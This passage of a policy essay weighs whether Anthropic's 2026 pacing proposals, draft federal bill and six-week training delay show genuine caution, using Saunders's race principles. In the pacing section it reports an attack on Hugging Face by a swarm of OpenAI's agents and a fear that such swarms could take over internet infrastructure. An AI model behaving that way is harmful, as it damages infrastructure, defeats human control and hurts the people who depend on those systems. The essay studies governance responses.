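However, Anthropic was wary of regulators before that dispute. The original version of California's SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division, a state body of AI specialists. Saunders says Anthropic successfully pushed to remove it in 2024, arguing that its mandate was vague and that its "opinions or political agenda" might lead it to harm developers, start-ups or innovation. The division could have advised the state's attorney general but not issued fines. Saunders thought a responsible company would have tried to improve it, though he gave Anthropic some credit for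 later accepting that the amended bill was workable.

Anthropic distrusted strong regulators when it was a smaller company, and still did when it was preparing the largest share listing on record. It is therefore unlikely to have invented the objection to protect its new lead. But the same objection would suit any company that disliked oversight, large or small, so Anthropic's consistency is weak evidence of caution.

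### The 2026 calls for pacing

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for a temporary global halt went further, but it depended on competitors' restraint. In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. In the passage quoted by Reece (2026), they made the modest claim that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight.

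Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that he had changed his mind because AI was now speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed embedded evaluators, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Hassabis joined Altman and Musk in supporting the essay, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

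The September call did not involve giving up any competitive advantage. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If every company slows down equally, none loses its rank. A cautious company would want this because it solves the collective action problem, but so would a company that was content with its rank and wanted to spend less defending it.

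Amodei's timing also has two possible explanations. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. But Anthropic was well behind the leaders in 2023 and had reached the front by 2026, so a critic can say that it saw value in slowing down only once it had a position to protect. His scientific reason is a good one, but the models and the company's rank changed over the same period, so we can't tell from the timing which change motivated him.

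On 30 November Amodei went further and published an essay setting out five principles for a federal law on frontier companies. The table compares them with the draft Anthropic had circulated weeks earlier. It draws on Cimino's and Calvin's accounts of the draft, and on summaries of the essay in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

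| Subject | October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Overrides state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | States may go further in most areas |
| Blocking a model | A court must find that catastrophe is imminent | Regulators may block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable |
| Outside testers | No government licence | Government agencies, or testers they license |
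| Assessing risk | Centred on disclosure and audits | Required whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally |
| Speed | No limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build the next one |
| Capability thresholds | None | No training or release past a threshold without matching safety improvements |

Amodei's essay answers several of the critics' main complaints. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz strongly agreed with him that federal law should set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and that it should not weaken companies' liability. But he asked who would judge the risk assessments, and suspected that a careless company could easily game them.

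Bullock still predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong laws, Common Dreams reported. He proposed testing this by writing the bill Amodei described and seeing whether Anthropic publicly supported it. Amodei has said he will make such a law one of his top priorities, so the company will find it hard to avoid taking a position on the bill.

The proposed waiting period helps show whether Anthropic would accept a rule that restricted it more than its rivals. The rule would mainly affect whichever company had the most capable new model and relied most on AI for research, and Anthropic uses AI heavily in its research. A slower rival could use the time to catch up. Anthropic already keeps new frontier models out of most research on their successors for 14 days, between a sixth and a quarter of the wait Amodei wants Congress to impose.

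Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, thought the proposal's waits were too short and that AI progress could still accelerate dramatically. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, said in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that established companies would write the rules and shut out everyone else. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but he gave no figures for the capability thresholds. Whoever sets those thresholds will decide which companies the law restrains.

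### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The company wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

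Anthropic also spent money and staff time on the work. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. The fixes are reassuring, but they also mean that the company had been building frontier models on systems with these flaws.

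Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would be nearly half of it. That autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that pace, Anthropic would lose as much progress in a six-week delay as it would have lost in twelve weeks a year earlier.

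The true cost was probably lower, because sales of existing models continued, as they had during OpenAI's pause. Freedom Bunker reported that it had also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it was better at detecting misuse. The hold on releases could cost more than the training delay, because it directly affects what customers can buy.

Investors did not seem worried, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after they began trading. The Associated Press report carried by WPXI did not explain the rise. Common Dreams wrote that Amodei posted the essay that Monday night, which would have been after the market closed, but Freedom Bunker was already reporting reactions to it at 11:34 a.m. New York time that day. If the announcement did raise the price, the delay may have earned Anthropic's owners more than it cost them, but executives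 could not have counted on that when they postponed training.

One hostile reader suggested that Anthropic wanted the government to stop self-improving AI because Google was on course to build it first. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November. But a company that feared losing to Google would be unlikely to give it six extra weeks by delaying. Amodei had also called for pacing in September, before those releases. The charge fits his request for a law better than the delay, because the law would slow Google too.

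Anthropic alone decides whether it has made enough progress to start training. Diario TI notes that Amodei presented the voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so nothing prevents the company from ending them early. The delay in training is still better evidence of caution than the calls for pacing, because Anthropic gave up some of its lead when no rival had agreed to do the same. A developer competing for position would have had less reason to do that.

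### Saunders's principles for the AGI race

Saunders wrote for people inside a developer, who have to decide what to do without being sure of their own judgment. His eight principles are:

1. Seek the broadest and most legitimate authority possible for a risky decision.
2. Don't impose serious risks on others without overwhelming evidence that the benefits are greater.
3. Have an exit strategy from any race.
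4. Keep accurate information about how close the race is.
5. Weigh the harm of a rival winning against the risks of racing.
6. Seriously try the alternatives, such as negotiation.
7. Don't give power to people or structures that nobody can hold to account.
8. Notice when you can't uphold your own principles.

Saunders defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad because it is better for the world if you win than if someone else does. By this definition, a company can be racing even if it doesn't affect how fast its rivals move. He thought anyone at a Western AGI company who would prefer the whole field to move more slowly should accept that their employer was in a race. Amodei denies that the "race to the top" is a rush to be first, but he now wants the field to slow down while Anthropic stays at the frontier. Saunders's description therefore seems to fit.

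The exit strategy Saunders wanted is stricter than anything Amodei has offered. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz objected that Amodei had not explained how the company would find this out. Saunders wanted the conditions in writing, with a realistic plan for what would happen next. He thought a company could stop making its models more capable and work on making them more reliable, and he did not expect it to send everyone home.

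Some of Saunders's principles cover mistakes that the six questions don't. A cautious and honest developer can still race against a competitor that isn't close, which he calls racing your own shadow. OpenAI's rush to solve the Navier-Stokes problem began with a rumour that was at least partly wrong, so better information would have mattered more than better motives.

His second principle raises a larger problem, because a developer could pass all six tests and still build something too dangerous. He suggested that benefits only 1.1 times as large as the risks could not justify a risky decision, though benefits 10 times as large might. He also ranked the evidence a company might offer, with a safety argument that is backed by testing and broadly accepted by the scientific community near the top. Fixing one dangerous behaviour without understanding its cause ranks near the bottom, since nobody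 knows how many similar faults remain. A company's willingness to lose money is not evidence that a model is safe, so it does not belong in this ranking.

### Where the tests disagree

The table sets the three cases against the six questions.

| Question | OpenAI's promise | Anthropic's draft bill | Pacing and the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cost more than it earns? | Not unless a rival qualifies | Unclear | Probably for the delay; not for the calls |
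| Would the developer accept being bound hardest? | Yes, on paper | Doubtful | Largely, for the waiting period |
| Does an outsider judge? | No | Partly | Under the proposed law, but not for the delay |
| Does it survive a change in rank? | Doubtful | Yes | Unclear |
| Do private and public proposals match? | Doubtful, on Saunders's account | No | Not until Anthropic backs a matching bill |
| Would it yield to a careful rival? | It promised to | Not relevant | No such promise |

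The favourable answers are not equally strong evidence, so counting them would be a mistake. OpenAI's promise does well on two of the most demanding questions, but only because OpenAI could make it as generous as it liked. The six-week delay is better evidence, although it includes no promise to yield to anyone, because Anthropic gave something up. The draft bill clearly passes only the test on rank, and that result shows only that Anthropic has long disliked strong regulators.

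Some of the tests also conflict. A developer that invites outsiders to judge it will usually gain public trust, which makes the invitation less of a sacrifice. A developer that keeps a burdensome precaution secret gives up the reputation it could have earned, but outsiders can't check its work. A company that yields to a careful rival may help create the concentrated power that others want to prevent.

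None of the tests can establish motives, because each compares an act with its circumstances, and people can do the same thing for different reasons. In a hypothetical company, the alignment team might want a six-week delay because they are afraid of the next model, the security team because they fear theft, and the finance director because a disaster soon after a share listing would be ruinous. All three would vote for the delay, so the model would get six more weeks of safety work even though the company had no single motive.

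Developers who learn that outsiders look for sacrifices can also choose ones that are easy to publicize. Acts that predate the tests, and documents that a company never expected to publish, are harder to stage. The 2024 argument over a small Californian advisory body is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's view of regulators than most of its later essays are.
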